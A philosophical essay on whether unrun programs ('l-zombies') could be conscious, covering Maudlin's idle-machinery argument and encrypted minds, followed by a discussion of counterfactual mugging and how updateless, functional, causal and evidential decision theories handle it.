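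Another critic compared an l-zombie to a pocket calculator that nobody ever switches on, which will never display the sum of 6 and 9 even if it works perfectly. Garrabrant then explained that he meant only that the program, as an abstract function, has the sentence "I believe I am conscious" as its output. The critic agreed, but thought this claim too weak to show that someone who is actually speaking might be an l-zombie.

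By this stage the disagreement was mainly about the word "output". A third commenter noted that statisticians have spent about a century studying what would have happened under other conditions, for example how a plot of land would have done with a different fertiliser. But a plot's yield also depends on the soil and weather, while a program's output depends only on its instructions and input. Garrabrant therefore seems right that an unrun program has an output, and his critics seem right that it has not said anything, so there are no mistaken l-zombies. This removes the awkward part of Fallenstein's defence, the supposed mistakes that nobody experiences.

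Disagreement about consciousness remained. One commenter suggested that consciousness is a property of running the program, not of the program itself. A program has some properties, such as its length, whether or not anyone runs it, but having been run is a different sort of property. Garrabrant thought consciousness, like length, does not depend on the program being run. He said the idea of an l-zombie is meaningless because none of us is ever run, and we are all just computations that would think what we are thinking if somebody ran them. The example of pi does not support this larger claim, since it shows only that a program's output does not depend on whether anyone runs it.

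### When predicting a program amounts to running it

If a program can be conscious only while it runs, it matters what counts as running. Somebody who wants to know whether the creatures would be happy may have to work out their lives in detail, and this might count as running the program and bring them into existence.

Some predictions clearly don't involve running the program. Someone who has seen a program turn 1 into 2, 5 into 10 and 100 into 200 can predict that it will turn 10,000 into 20,000 without running it or ever seeing its instructions. A person can also read a short program that would fire nuclear missiles and then return 0, and predict both results without firing any missiles. People can sometimes prove that a program will never stop, which they could not discover just by running it.

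The critic of l-zombies replied that analyzing a program thoroughly enough amounts to running it. In his example, Bob claims that he has no software for running JavaScript programs, only a tool that reads each program and works out what it would have produced if run. Alice points out that software for running JavaScript does exactly this. The critic also doubted that anyone could answer every question in a long conversation as an unrun program would have answered it without running the program.

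Many cases fall between these examples. Someone who remembers how a friend behaved before can predict that the friend will refuse a bribe, without recreating the friend's thoughts. Predicting everything the friend would say over an evening is much harder, and there may be no shortcut like the formula for adding up the numbers from 1 to 100.

A predictor that gets the right answers may not have run the program. *The conscious tape* notes that if consciousness is computed, it should not matter how the output is produced, so long as it is right. By that standard, even a lucky guess would count as a run. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) sets a stricter standard. A physical system implements a program only if its physical states correspond to the program's states and change as the program requires, for every input the program covers and not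 just the one it receives. On this view, consciousness may also depend on the system's internal mechanisms. A giant table that lists the right answer to every possible question could behave exactly like a person without having the same internal structure.

By their standard, remembering how a friend behaved does not run the friend's mind, but a detailed simulation probably does. B's curiosity and kindness could therefore conflict, because if there is no shortcut, B can only find out whether the creatures would suffer by having something go through the steps of their suffering.

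### Maudlin's idle machinery

If we require a system to respond correctly to inputs it never receives, then whether a person is in pain now could depend on what some part of a machine would have done in a situation that never arises. In *Computation and Consciousness*, Maudlin (1989) based an argument against computational theories of consciousness on this strange consequence.

He argued that three claims cannot all be true:

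- For some program and input, anything that runs the program on that input has a certain experience, such as a toothache.
- Nothing has the experience unless it is performing some non-trivial computation.
- What a system experiences at a given time depends only on its physical activity at that time.

A computational theory needs the first two claims. The third seems natural because a toothache happens at a particular time, and an object that does nothing and touches nothing should not be able to start or stop it.

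Maudlin asks how little a machine could do and still run the program. He begins with Klara, a clockwork machine that runs the toothache program and stores information in a row of water troughs, each full or empty to represent one of two symbols. He rearranges the troughs into the order in which Klara visits them, using pipes to connect two troughs wherever it returns to an earlier one.

He then replaces Klara with Olympia, who at first is just a moving arm. The arm passes along the row from left to right, filling or emptying each trough exactly as Klara would have. But it would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained. It only repeats a recorded performance, so by the second claim it has no toothache.

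Maudlin then adds a copy of Klara at each trough, frozen in the state that Klara would have reached at that point. A block of wood holds the copy's gears still, and a chain connects the block to a float in the trough. If the water level differs from the level in the recorded run, the float moves and pulls the block away. The arm then stops and the copy takes over. Olympia would now respond correctly to any arrangement of water, so she is running the program. By the first claim, she has a toothache when the troughs start out as they did in the recorded run.

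But on that run no float rises or falls, and no copy of Klara moves. The arm does just what it did before Maudlin added them. If experience depends only on physical activity, the idle machinery cannot have given Olympia a toothache, so the three claims contradict each other.

Smaller changes make the problem clearer. Suppose someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each frozen Klara without touching them. If the wooden block came out, the gears would now jam, so Olympia no longer runs the program. Her toothache should therefore stop, although the metal does nothing. Or suppose the chains slowly rust over many runs. Once they are too weak to pull the blocks out, the toothache should be gone, even though the arm moves as before.

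A defender of the computational theory could say that changing what a system would do also changes its physical activity. Maudlin answers with a pinball table. If someone removes a few pins that the ball never comes near, the ball rolls exactly as before, although a shot that would have hit them would now go differently. He also imagines two brain scans that show the same neurons firing. Between the scans, someone cuts a connection that the brain wasn't using. On the computational theory, the person might have been conscious only during the first scan because of that cut.

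Others have tried to save the theory by denying that Olympia computes. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that in a real computation the input actively causes what the machine does, but Olympia's arm moves regardless of the water. *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* (2016) reports Colin Klein's objection that Olympia is a kind of *oracle machine*, which is given answers instead of working them out. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, thinks that Maudlin has confused a method for computing something with actually computing it.

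Barnes's reply is plausible, but it concedes much of Maudlin's argument. Maudlin concluded that having the right program is not enough for consciousness, because the program's structure must also be present in the system's physical causes and effects. He did not limit consciousness to brains, and he said that his argument leaves open whether a mind could consist of silicon chips or water pipes. Barnes reaches a similar result by including the causal requirement in the definition of computing.

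*The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) offers a compromise. A machine that has lost its spare machinery may still be performing a computation complex enough for consciousness if it checks at each step whether its run has gone off course, whereas a machine that just replays a recording is not. Olympia's floats perform a very simple check of this sort.

In an online discussion, Brent Meeker objected that the argument works only in a world without quantum mechanics, because in ours the alternatives always happen with some probability. Maudlin had partly anticipated this, saying that his point about the pinball table would hold even if matter were solid and completely inert. A theory that makes consciousness depend on computation alone should work in such a world too.

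The argument bears on B's case because the frozen Klaras are like small unrun computations surrounding a real one. If the computational theory is right, what they would have done affects whether Olympia feels anything. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the conflict this way: computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. But even the computational theory that Maudlin attacks requires the program to run, so neither he nor his opponents have to say that the creatures in an unrun program are conscious.

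Unrun programs would be conscious if consciousness depended only on computation as an abstract object, and not on physical activity. In the same discussion as Meeker, Stathis Papaioannou observed that Maudlin's result is consistent with this possibility, which would fit Garrabrant's view. But Papaioannou also noted that one could equally conclude that a mere recording is conscious, or that any physical activity is. Maudlin's argument gives no reason to prefer the abstract option to these or to his own conclusion.

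### Encrypted minds

Fallenstein had no rule for deciding when a physical process is running a given mind, and called this a weak point of the l-zombie idea. Encryption shows how hard it would be to find such a rule.

Suppose you want a stranger to add 3 and 4 without learning either number. You add a secret 10 to each and hand over 13 and 14. The stranger returns 27, and you subtract 20 to get 7. *Fully homomorphic encryption* does something similar for any program, using much better codes. The computer works on scrambled data throughout and produces a scrambled answer that can't be read without the key. In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Scott Aaronson asks whether a simulated person would be conscious if the simulation were encrypted this way and the key were lost.

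In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, jessicata (2025) argues that if digital minds can be conscious at all, they are probably conscious when they run encrypted, even if the key has been destroyed. Suppose a company encrypts the simulated people it uses as workers, so that the work gets done without anybody experiencing it. It would be surprising if this succeeded, because the company could decrypt everything the workers had thought and written. So the workers are probably conscious while the key is nearby. Moving the key a centimetre further away should make no difference, and the same goes for each further centimetre until the key is a light year away. Destroying it there should make no difference either, since the workers' experiences can hardly depend on a distant event that has not affected them.

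The first step is doubtful, because getting the right result does not always require going through the original process. But an encrypted simulation is not much of a shortcut, because it carries out a scrambled version of every step of that process. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of the same encryption to argue for the opposite conclusion, that no computer program could produce experiences like those of a typical human being.

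If your secret number had been 5, the stranger's 13 and 14 would have stood for 8 and 9, and 27 would have stood for 17. Nobody could tell from the stranger's work alone which sum it was. Serious encryption is different, because someone with enough time could in principle find the key. But it would take so long that, if jessicata is right, an encrypted mind knows things about its own experience that nobody could feasibly work out from a complete physical description of the computer. She takes this as a sign that reality contains more computing power or more information than physics describes, unless minds somehow go beyond reality itself. One commenter, however, saw no reason why knowing the physical state of a brain should make its contents easy to work out.

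A more extreme possibility came up in the discussion of l-zombies. With a sufficiently contrived interpretation, the movements of the molecules in a cup of hot tea match the steps of any program. If that counted as running a program, there would be no unrun programs, and B's creatures would live and die in every cup of tea. Kanai and Ma rule this out by requiring the states in the interpretation to be real divisions in the system that affect how it behaves, rather than groupings an observer has invented. This requirement is sensible for tea, but its implications are less clear for an encrypted computer, whose states affect its behaviour but mean nothing to anyone without the key.

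### Whether anyone can affect an unrun program

Nobody can change what follows from the creatures' rule. But at the end of Garrabrant's dialogue, B claims to be able to change "my own little piece of mathematics", meaning the output of B's own decision procedure.

Nesov uses a puzzle about two boxes to explain how this could work. One box contains $1,000. The other contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. He writes the situation as a program with no inputs that contains both the agent's procedure and the predictor's. The two procedures give the same output, even though they may work differently. The whole program therefore has a fixed output, the amount of money the agent gets.

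The agent does not know this output but can prove two statements:

- If I take one box, the program's output is 1,000,000.
- If I take both, the program's output is 1,000.

The agent takes one box because of this proof. That makes the "if" part of the second statement false, so the statement is logically true whatever number it contains. But the agent could not have known beforehand which statement would be true for this reason. On Nesov's account, statements about an agent's own decision are special because the agent can make them true by deciding. When it does, it also settles everything that follows from them, including what the predictor expected.

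The program outputs 1,000,000 because the agent's procedure weighs the two options and prefers the larger sum. The agent's reasoning therefore matters to the output in a way it wouldn't if the agent were merely discovering a fact about pi. But "change" is too strong a word for this, because the output was always going to be 1,000,000.

This gives B some influence over unrun programs, but only those that contain B's decision procedure or one with the same output. If an unrun program includes someone who decides exactly as B does, B's decision to be generous settles that this person decides generously too. The Game of Life creatures presumably include nobody like that, so B's decisions do not settle what they do. B accepts in the dialogue that our world is much easier to change than theirs.

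Even where B has such influence, it is hard to know how to use it. Generosity leads to happy lives in some unrun programs that contain B's procedure and to disaster in others. B would need weights like Garrabrant's to decide which programs count for more. An unrun program can affect the actual world in a more definite way if somebody predicts its output and acts on the prediction. A prediction from past behaviour might be enough, though some commenters thought that predicting the output would require running the program.

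### Caring only about what somebody runs

Many people will think these difficulties come from caring about the wrong thing. On their view, a person matters wherever they exist, even in a distant galaxy or a computer simulation, but someone who doesn't exist anywhere doesn't matter. A commenter on Fallenstein's article suspected that people who care about non-existent things secretly picture them as existing, like an entry on a form with the "exists" box left blank.

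This fits B's sympathy, since it is difficult to wish the creatures happy lives without imagining that they exist to enjoy them, but it does not fit B's hope about the laws. B can have that hope without picturing anyone, just as a person can hope that a conjecture is true.

The view also allows the outputs of unrun programs to matter. If somebody is about to run a program whose output is a life of agony, that is an excellent reason to stop them, because someone would exist and suffer if it ran. If the program is never run, nobody is in pain and there is nothing to put right.

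If consciousness belongs to the program itself, as Garrabrant believes, it is harder to explain why it would be urgent to stop a computer from simulating a person in agony. The person would be conscious whether or not anybody ran the program, so switching off the computer would not end the pain. Garrabrant could reply that running the program puts the agony into our world as well, and that he cares a good deal about our world because its laws are fairly simple. That gives him a reason to switch off the computer, but his concern then depends on which world contains the agony, even though the sufferer's experience is the same in each. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a run can say more simply that switching off the computer stops the pain.

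## Counterfactual mugging and gains in worlds that are not actual

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, published on LessWrong in 2009, Nesov described a decision problem based on the idea that unrun programs can affect the actual world through predictions. The question is whether a person should give up money for a gain she knows she will never receive, because the gain occurs only in a world that is not actual.

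### Nesov's problem

Omega, an imaginary being who predicts people reliably and never lies, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Paying will not change anything else, and you will never meet Omega again. You heard about the offer only after the coin landed, so you could not commit to paying beforehand, for example by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused.

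Nesov adds that the coin is deterministic, so it lands the same way in nearly all quantum branches, and practically nobody anywhere receives the $10,000. Otherwise, you could pay to benefit real people in other branches, much as Greaves's Alice might care about her successors. The coin is still fair in the sense that someone who cannot tell how it will land should give each result a probability of one half.

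Treating each dollar as one unit of utility, the expected utilities before the toss are:

EU(pay if asked) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = −50 + 5,000 = 4,950

EU(refuse if asked) = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

So before the toss, it is much better to be someone who will pay. But you now know that the coin landed tails, so paying would lose you $100 and gain you nothing.

### What the decision theories imply

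Causal decision theorists compare what each act would cause. Paying causes the loss of $100, so they refuse.

Evidential decision theorists judge each act by how good they would expect things to be if they learned they had performed it. In Newcomb's problem, they take only one box, because doing so is excellent evidence that the box contains $1,000,000. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice cannot change what is already inside. Both refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Paying is evidence that Omega would have given you $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but you already know it landed tails, so paying is not evidence that you will receive anything.

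An updateless agent does not choose an act on its own. She chooses a *policy*, which assigns an act to every situation she might face, and she compares policies by the probabilities she had before observing anything. In *SUDT*, Fallenstein sets out a simple version of this method, in which the value of a policy π is:

V(π) = Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π))

The sum runs over the possible worlds w. P(w) is the world's probability before any observation, and o(w, π) is the outcome of following policy π in that world. In the mugging, the sum is 4,950 for paying and 0 for refusing, so she pays. Fallenstein observes that the formula makes it hard to see why anyone would disagree, because nothing in it specifies which world the agent is in.

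Under Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *functional decision theory*, an agent should choose as if she were deciding the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is computed, including in a predictor's calculations. Whether she pays depends on whether she updates on the coin toss before choosing. According to *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, a common reading of the theory does worse than updateless choice when the coin is deterministic.

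All these theorists could agree that someone who hears about the offer before the toss should, if she can, bind herself to pay. They disagree about whether she should pay if she made no such arrangement and already knows the result.

### Four reasons to pay

A person may pay because she cares what happens in the heads world, even though that world is not actual. She wants the version of herself there to have $10,000, much as Ann's friend was glad that Ann would have got the kidney on tails.

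Someone else may think nothing outside the actual world matters and still pay, because she thinks being rational means carrying out the policy that looked best beforehand. She still counts the $10,000 after the toss, whereas the sailor stopped counting storm damage once she learned her boat was sound.

A person may also pay because she has made herself into someone who pays, as she would want to do if she expected to meet Omega tomorrow. A commenter on Nesov's article argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who does X in situation Y must actually do X "when Y turns up". This is good advice for someone with time to prepare, but the person in Nesov's example had no warning, so she can only ask what sort of person she would have become if she had known.

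Finally, she may suspect that she is a detailed simulation, which Omega is running to predict whether the real person would pay the $100. If so, the coin may really have landed heads, and her answer may decide whether the real person gets $10,000. This would be an ordinary causal reason to pay, but it assumes that Omega predicts by simulating her and not just from her past behaviour, that a simulated person would care whether the original gets the money, and that Omega would falsely tell a simulated person that the coin landed tails. If Omega never lies, even to the people it simulates, she can infer that she is not one of them.

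Of the people who pay, only the one who cares about the heads world for its own sake has a preference for something non-actual. Someone who pays because it is the best policy wants to choose well under uncertainty, someone who has made herself the kind of person who pays is acting in character, and someone who suspects she is in a simulation hopes that the money is in the actual world. But someone who accepts Dai's view that probabilities are degrees of caring about possible worlds cannot separate following the best policy from caring about the heads world, because refusing to update her probabilities means continuing to care about that world.

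### Discounting the heads world

We can test how much someone cares about the heads world by changing the prize. Suppose she gives the actual world a weight of 1 and the heads world, which she knows is not actual, a weight of *d*. If the prize on heads would have been G dollars, paying is worth:

−100 + d × G

So she pays if d is greater than 100/G. For the original prize of $10,000, she pays if d is above 0.01. Dai suggested a version with a prize of only $101, in which she pays only if d is above 100/101, or about 0.99.

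A policy-follower pays in both versions. With the smaller prize, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 101 − 0.5 × 100 = 0.5, which is still more than 0. Someone who assigns probability *q* to being the simulation, and who cares about the original as much as herself, pays if q × G exceeds (1 − q) × 100.

| Why she pays | Prize of $10,000 | Prize of $101 |
|---|---|---|
| She cares about the heads world | If d is above 0.01 | If d is above about 0.99 |
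| The policy was best beforehand | Always | Always |
| She made herself into someone who follows such policies | Always | Always |
| She may be Omega's simulation | If q is above about 0.0099 | If q is above about 0.4975 |

Agreeing to pay for $10,000 therefore shows very little, since even someone who cares a hundred times less about the heads world than about the actual one is close to paying. People who pay in the original problem but refuse when the prize is $101 are not following the updateless policy. They may care about non-actual worlds, but only weakly, or they may think there is a small chance that they are in a simulation.

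Even if someone pays when the prize is only $101, we cannot tell why, because a policy-follower and a person who cares equally about both worlds would both pay. A biased coin separates them better. Suppose the prize is $10,000 again, but the coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of 0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90, so the policy-follower refuses. Someone who cares equally about every world, however improbable it was, still pays. But someone who cares about worlds in proportion to their original probabilities makes the same calculation as the policy-follower, so we cannot distinguish them by any choice of this kind.

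Giving weight to the heads world need not make a person's preferences inconsistent. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies preferences that depend on both what happens and what would have happened under each alternative decision. Critics had argued that such preferences can be intransitive and can make a person a *money pump*, someone who accepts a series of trades that leaves her poorer. The paper proves that preferences with a utility function of this kind satisfy John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms, including transitivity, provided that each option is described by all these outcomes and not just the one that comes about. For example, two treatments might each cure a patient, but only one might cure someone who would have died under the other. The theorem concerns alternative decisions rather than alternative coin tosses,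 so it does not cover the mugging directly. It weakens the charge that caring about what is not actual is incoherent in itself, but it does not show that anyone ought to care.

### A coin with one chance in a thousand

Fallenstein prefers a version with much higher stakes. Omega tosses a coin that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads, and it lands heads. You must choose H or T. If you choose H, Omega will create a benevolent artificial intelligence that gives humanity a very good future. If you choose T, Omega will destroy humanity. But if the coin had landed tails, Omega would have predicted what you would choose on heads, then created the good future if the prediction was T and destroyed humanity if it was H.

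| Your choice if the coin lands heads | Heads (1 in 1,000) | Tails (999 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| H | Good future | Humanity destroyed |
| T | Humanity destroyed | Good future |

If the good future has a utility of 1 and destruction has 0, the policy of choosing H is worth 0.001 and the policy of choosing T is worth 0.999. An updateless agent therefore chooses T, even though she knows that the coin landed heads and that her choice will destroy everyone.

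Choosing T in this case requires far more concern for a world that is not actual than paying does in the original case. Choosing H is worth 1 in the actual world, while choosing T is worth d × 1 in the tails world. So T is better only if d is greater than 1, that is, if she cares more about the tails world than about the actual one. If she cares in proportion to the original probabilities, she gives the tails world 999 times the weight of her own. Someone who pays Omega $100 out of sympathy for her counterpart has no reason to care that much.

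In another variant, Omega tossed the coin a million years ago and would have turned the star system Alpha Centauri purple if it had landed tails. Nobody has ever seen Alpha Centauri purple, so you would never have had a reason to make yourself into someone who chooses T. In 2010 Fallenstein thought this kind of self-modification was the only good reason to choose T, and concluded that you should choose H.

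Fallenstein later changed this answer. If the coin had landed tails, you might never have existed, but the program that computes your decisions would still have had an output, even if nobody ran it. Fallenstein would call this unrun program an l-zombie. Omega could have predicted its output and used it to decide humanity's fate. Fallenstein concluded that the program should choose as if it did not know how the coin had landed, and so choose T.

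The variant shows that an agent's following the best policy and her being the agent she would have made herself into are different reasons for a choice. They support the same choice when she could at some time have been ignorant of the toss. Here she never was, so she has reason to choose T only if she follows the policy that is best from a standpoint before her life began. Fallenstein's argument for taking that standpoint shows that an unrun program can make a difference, but not why the person who actually exists should sacrifice humanity for a difference that was never made.

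Fallenstein also asked whether you should be cheerful when you choose T, since by the original odds you have probably just saved humanity, and answered no. If the coin has landed heads, a conscious person would be cheerful while humanity faced destruction, and nothing good would come of that. So you should choose T and be deeply sad about it. This advice is odd for someone who values the good future in the tails world for its own sake, because she has something to be glad about. It makes more sense for someone who follows the policy but whose feelings are about the world she lives in.

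### A million people in separate rooms

Updating can also cause problems when nobody knows how the coin landed. In a problem that Fallenstein takes from another LessWrong contributor, Omega puts a million people in separate rooms and tosses the same biased coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks everyone to choose H or T; if it lands tails, Omega asks only one person, picked at random. Humanity gets the good future if everyone who is asked chooses the letter that matches the coin.

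Suppose Omega asks you to choose H or T after a coin flip that had a 0.001 chance of heads. You were certain to be asked on heads, but had only a one in a million chance of being asked on tails. Given that you were asked, the odds of heads are about 1,000 to 1, because 0.001 × 1 is about 1,000 times 0.999 × 0.000001. It seems that you should choose H. But if everyone reasons this way, humanity survives only if the coin lands heads, so its chance of survival is 0.001, compared with 0.999 if everyone chooses T.

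Everyone wants the same thing, and they would all have agreed to choose T had they met beforehand. The case supports following the best policy without requiring you to care about a world you know is not actual, since you cannot rule out tails. But it does not show that updating was the mistake. You share the decision with 999,999 others on heads but make it alone on tails. If you count only a millionth of the responsibility on heads, the comparison becomes 0.001 × 0.000001 for H against 0.999 × 0.000001 for T, and you choose T even after updating. A commenter made a similar point about a related case with copies of one person.

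### Updating as indifference

Updating on the coin toss gives the same decision in Nesov's problem as setting d to 0. This suggests that an agent who updates may consider the other worlds possible but be indifferent to what happens in worlds where she does not exist as an observer with her current evidence. Fallenstein found this idea more principled than the other ways of defending updating.

Formally, we multiply the utility of each world by 1 if the observer exists there and by 0 if she does not. In the mugging, nobody asks you for money in the heads world, so its utility is multiplied by 0. Paying then scores 0.5 × (−100) = −50 and refusing scores 0. Ordinary updating gives −100 and 0. The ranking is the same because updating only divides both scores by the probability of tails, 0.5.

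The idea runs into difficulty when a choice affects whether the observer exists. Fallenstein imagines that you wake in the year 2100 and find that Omega has given you a button. In a mild version, pressing it costs you $1. Omega gives you the button only if humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press it, or if humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you would not. Suppose the two outcomes were equally likely, Omega is never wrong, and a flourishing humanity is worth 1,000 and an extinct one 0.

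| | All worlds count | Only worlds where you hold the button count |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 0.5 × 999 + 0.5 × 0 = 499.5 | 0.5 × 999 = 499.5 |
| Do not press | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 0 = 500 | 0.5 × 0 = 0 |

If an agent cares only about worlds where she holds the button, she presses it as if that could save humanity. Pressing only determines the case in which she receives the button, and has no effect on humanity's fate.

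An evidential decision theorist who updates in the ordinary way also presses, since pressing is evidence that humanity has flourished. A causal decision theorist does not, because she treats humanity's fate as already settled, so pressing would only cost her $1. The case is therefore a serious problem for the idea that updating is indifference, but it does not show that everyone should stop updating.

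Fallenstein gives two further reasons in a discussion below *SUDT*. First, Fallenstein personally still cared about the real world when imagining being a program that nobody runs but whose output affects it. Second, the idea requires a utility for not existing. Adding the same amount to every utility normally changes no decision, but if worlds without the observer always count as 0, adding 10 to all the others can change whether the observer would choose to exist. Ordinary updating involves no such number, so the idea seems to add something to updating rather than explain it.

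### When payers gain whichever way the coin lands

In the *counterfactual prisoner's dilemma*, a later variant from LessWrong, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
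| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 |

Someone who always pays ends up with $9,900 in the actual world, while someone who always ignores the other result gets nothing. The commenter who proposed the case couldn't think of an opposite one, where the agent who ignores the other result is certain to do better, and took this as a sign that the payer is more rational.

The case is a good argument against ignoring on principle what one would have done, but it does not show that anyone should pay in Nesov's original problem. Someone can decide to keep to a policy only when it leaves her better off whichever way the coin lands. She will then always pay in the symmetric version and refuse in the original, where paying leaves her $100 poorer on tails. This compromise seems no more arbitrary than the updateless rule, and she never has to lose money for a world that isn't actual,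 though one participant in the discussion thought this sort of compromise unprincipled.

LessWrong's reference entry *counterfactual mugging* reports a distinction between *all-upside* cases, where an updateless agent does better in the situation she is actually in, and *mixed-upside* cases, where the benefit goes to other possible selves. A standard all-upside case is Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once they arrive. When she reaches the cash machine she would rather keep the money, but people who would keep it never reach the city, so she is alive because she is someone who pays. Counterfactual mugging is a mixed-upside case, because the person Omega asks for $100 gets nothing for being someone who pays.

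Mixed-upside cases can arise without a being like Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game equivalent to the mugging. Alice draws a card that is high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob loses p² if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high, so he does best by stating what he believes. He cannot see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

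Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she is the kind of person who shows low cards, then whenever she hides a card Bob will know it is high, and she will lose $1. If high and low are equally likely, showing low cards costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says one half and she loses 25 cents each time.

When Alice holds a low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents but saves her 75 cents in a world where she drew a high one. If she cares about that world with a weight of d, she hides the card only if d is above 1/3. Garrabrant prefers this example because Omega seems to be playing a trick in the mugging, whereas Alice creates this situation herself by wanting to keep a secret. Hiding the card seems less eccentric than paying Omega, but Alice still loses money by doing it if this is the only game she ever plays.

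### Refusing from where one stands

Nesov asked whether giving up the $100 is "an example of winning". People who favour taking only one box in Newcomb's problem often say that rational agents end up rich. But in the mugging, someone who refuses to pay ends up richer in the actual world. She can accept that she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads but deny that this matters now, so repeating it won't persuade her.

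The payer can answer that "richer" should mean richer on average over both results of the toss, since the problem describes both. But this assumes that the decision should be judged from before the toss, which is the point in dispute. A theorist designing an agent to face many future muggings should clearly make it pay. It does not follow that someone who faces a single mugging, and has already lost the toss, should judge her decision from the designer's standpoint.

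One commenter compared Omega to a friend called Bob. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are away, so Bob buys you one with his own money, and it loses. Most people would probably agree that you owe him $100, even though you gained nothing. But unlike Omega, Bob spent money on your behalf. Other commenters pointed out that you have a friendship with Bob to keep up, and that you may want similar favours from him in future. The intuition that you should repay Bob therefore gives little support to paying Omega.

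### No-mega

Another imaginary predictor, *No-mega*, never asks you for anything. It predicts what you would have done if Omega had asked you for $100, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused.

Suppose you will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega with probability 1 − p. The policy of paying Omega is worth 4,950 × (1 − p), and the policy of refusing is worth 10,000 × p. Paying is better if:

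4,950 × (1 − p) > 10,000 × p, so p < 4,950/14,950 ≈ 0.331

Nobody has met either predictor, but if you are equally likely to meet each of them, refusing is better, with an expected gain of 5,000 compared with 2,475 for paying. Whether to be someone who pays therefore depends on how likely you are to meet each one.

Nesov replied that he was recommending payment only in the exact situation he described, where Omega has appeared and there is no sign of No-mega, not a promise to pay anyone who asks. But a critic pointed out that an updateless agent is not supposed to change her probabilities after meeting Omega. If she updates on that, she seems to have no reason not to update on the coin too.

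Defenders answered that an updateless agent can act differently in different situations, as long as she keeps fixed the probabilities she uses to choose a policy. They also argued that another predictor might pay $10,000 to people who would pay Omega. If this predictor and No-mega are equally likely, their effects cancel out, and the choice depends only on Omega's own offer.

This answer is reasonable, but it depends on guesses about beings for which there is no evidence. An updateless agent has to assign No-mega a prior probability, whereas an agent who updates on everything she has seen can ignore it. Someone who cares directly about non-actual worlds has the same problem as the updateless agent. If she gives equal weight to the world where Omega's coin landed heads and to one where No-mega appeared, paying gains her $10,000 in the first and loses her $10,000 in the second. These cancel,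 leaving only the $100 loss in the actual world, so she should refuse to pay.

### MacAskill's bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a principle called *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, if you know for certain what state the world is in and how much utility each act will give you, you should choose the act with the most utility. The person Omega asks for money knows both, so if only actual money counts, the principle implies that she should refuse.

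He supports it with an example. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right costs $100. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because it predicted that you would take Right, and it would have put no bomb there if it had predicted Left. It makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and you will never meet another predictor, or anyone else.

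Causal and evidential decision theorists take Right. But *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* shows that functional decision theory recommends Left. Before the prediction, the policy of taking Left saves $100 and carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death. It is the better policy unless that is worse than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. So you should take Left, even though you can see the bomb.

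*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, from August 2025, replies that such criticisms overlook what its author calls *subjunctive dependence*. Two systems are subjunctively dependent if they compute the same function, as you and a calculator do when you both work out 34 + 42. The predictor computes your decision procedure, so if that procedure output Left, the predictor would almost certainly have left the box empty. This explains why Left is the better policy beforehand, but a critic can accept all of it and still object that you can see the bomb, so if you take Left, you are in the one case where the prediction was wrong.

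In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz published his referee report for a philosophy journal on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He says there that he thinks their account is wrong, and he explains why it has had so little success among academic philosophers.

Defenders of policies have a better reply to Guaranteed Payoffs than to the example. Suppose a predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin at two dollars to one, but pays your winnings only if it predicts that you would pay if you lost. If you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you will refuse to pay after losing, so you can never collect on such a bet, however good the odds.

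The bomb case is a strong objection to following the best policy whatever one sees, but it has little force against someone who pays Omega because she cares about the heads world. If she took Left, she would burn to death in the actual world to save $100 in another, which would be absurd even if she cared about both worlds equally. She can also answer Guaranteed Payoffs, because the principle is about utility. If some of her utility comes from the heads world, paying $100 for $10,000 there may be the act with the most utility.

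### Binding oneself

Some writers accept that paying is bad for the person who pays but think she should do it anyway, because she would have bound herself to. Under the philosopher Christopher Meacham's *cohesive decision theory*, an agent should do what she would have bound herself to do. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* calls it the closest academic relative of functional decision theory. The two theories seem to give the same advice, apart from how they treat counterfactuals, and under both it is rational to take the box with the bomb.

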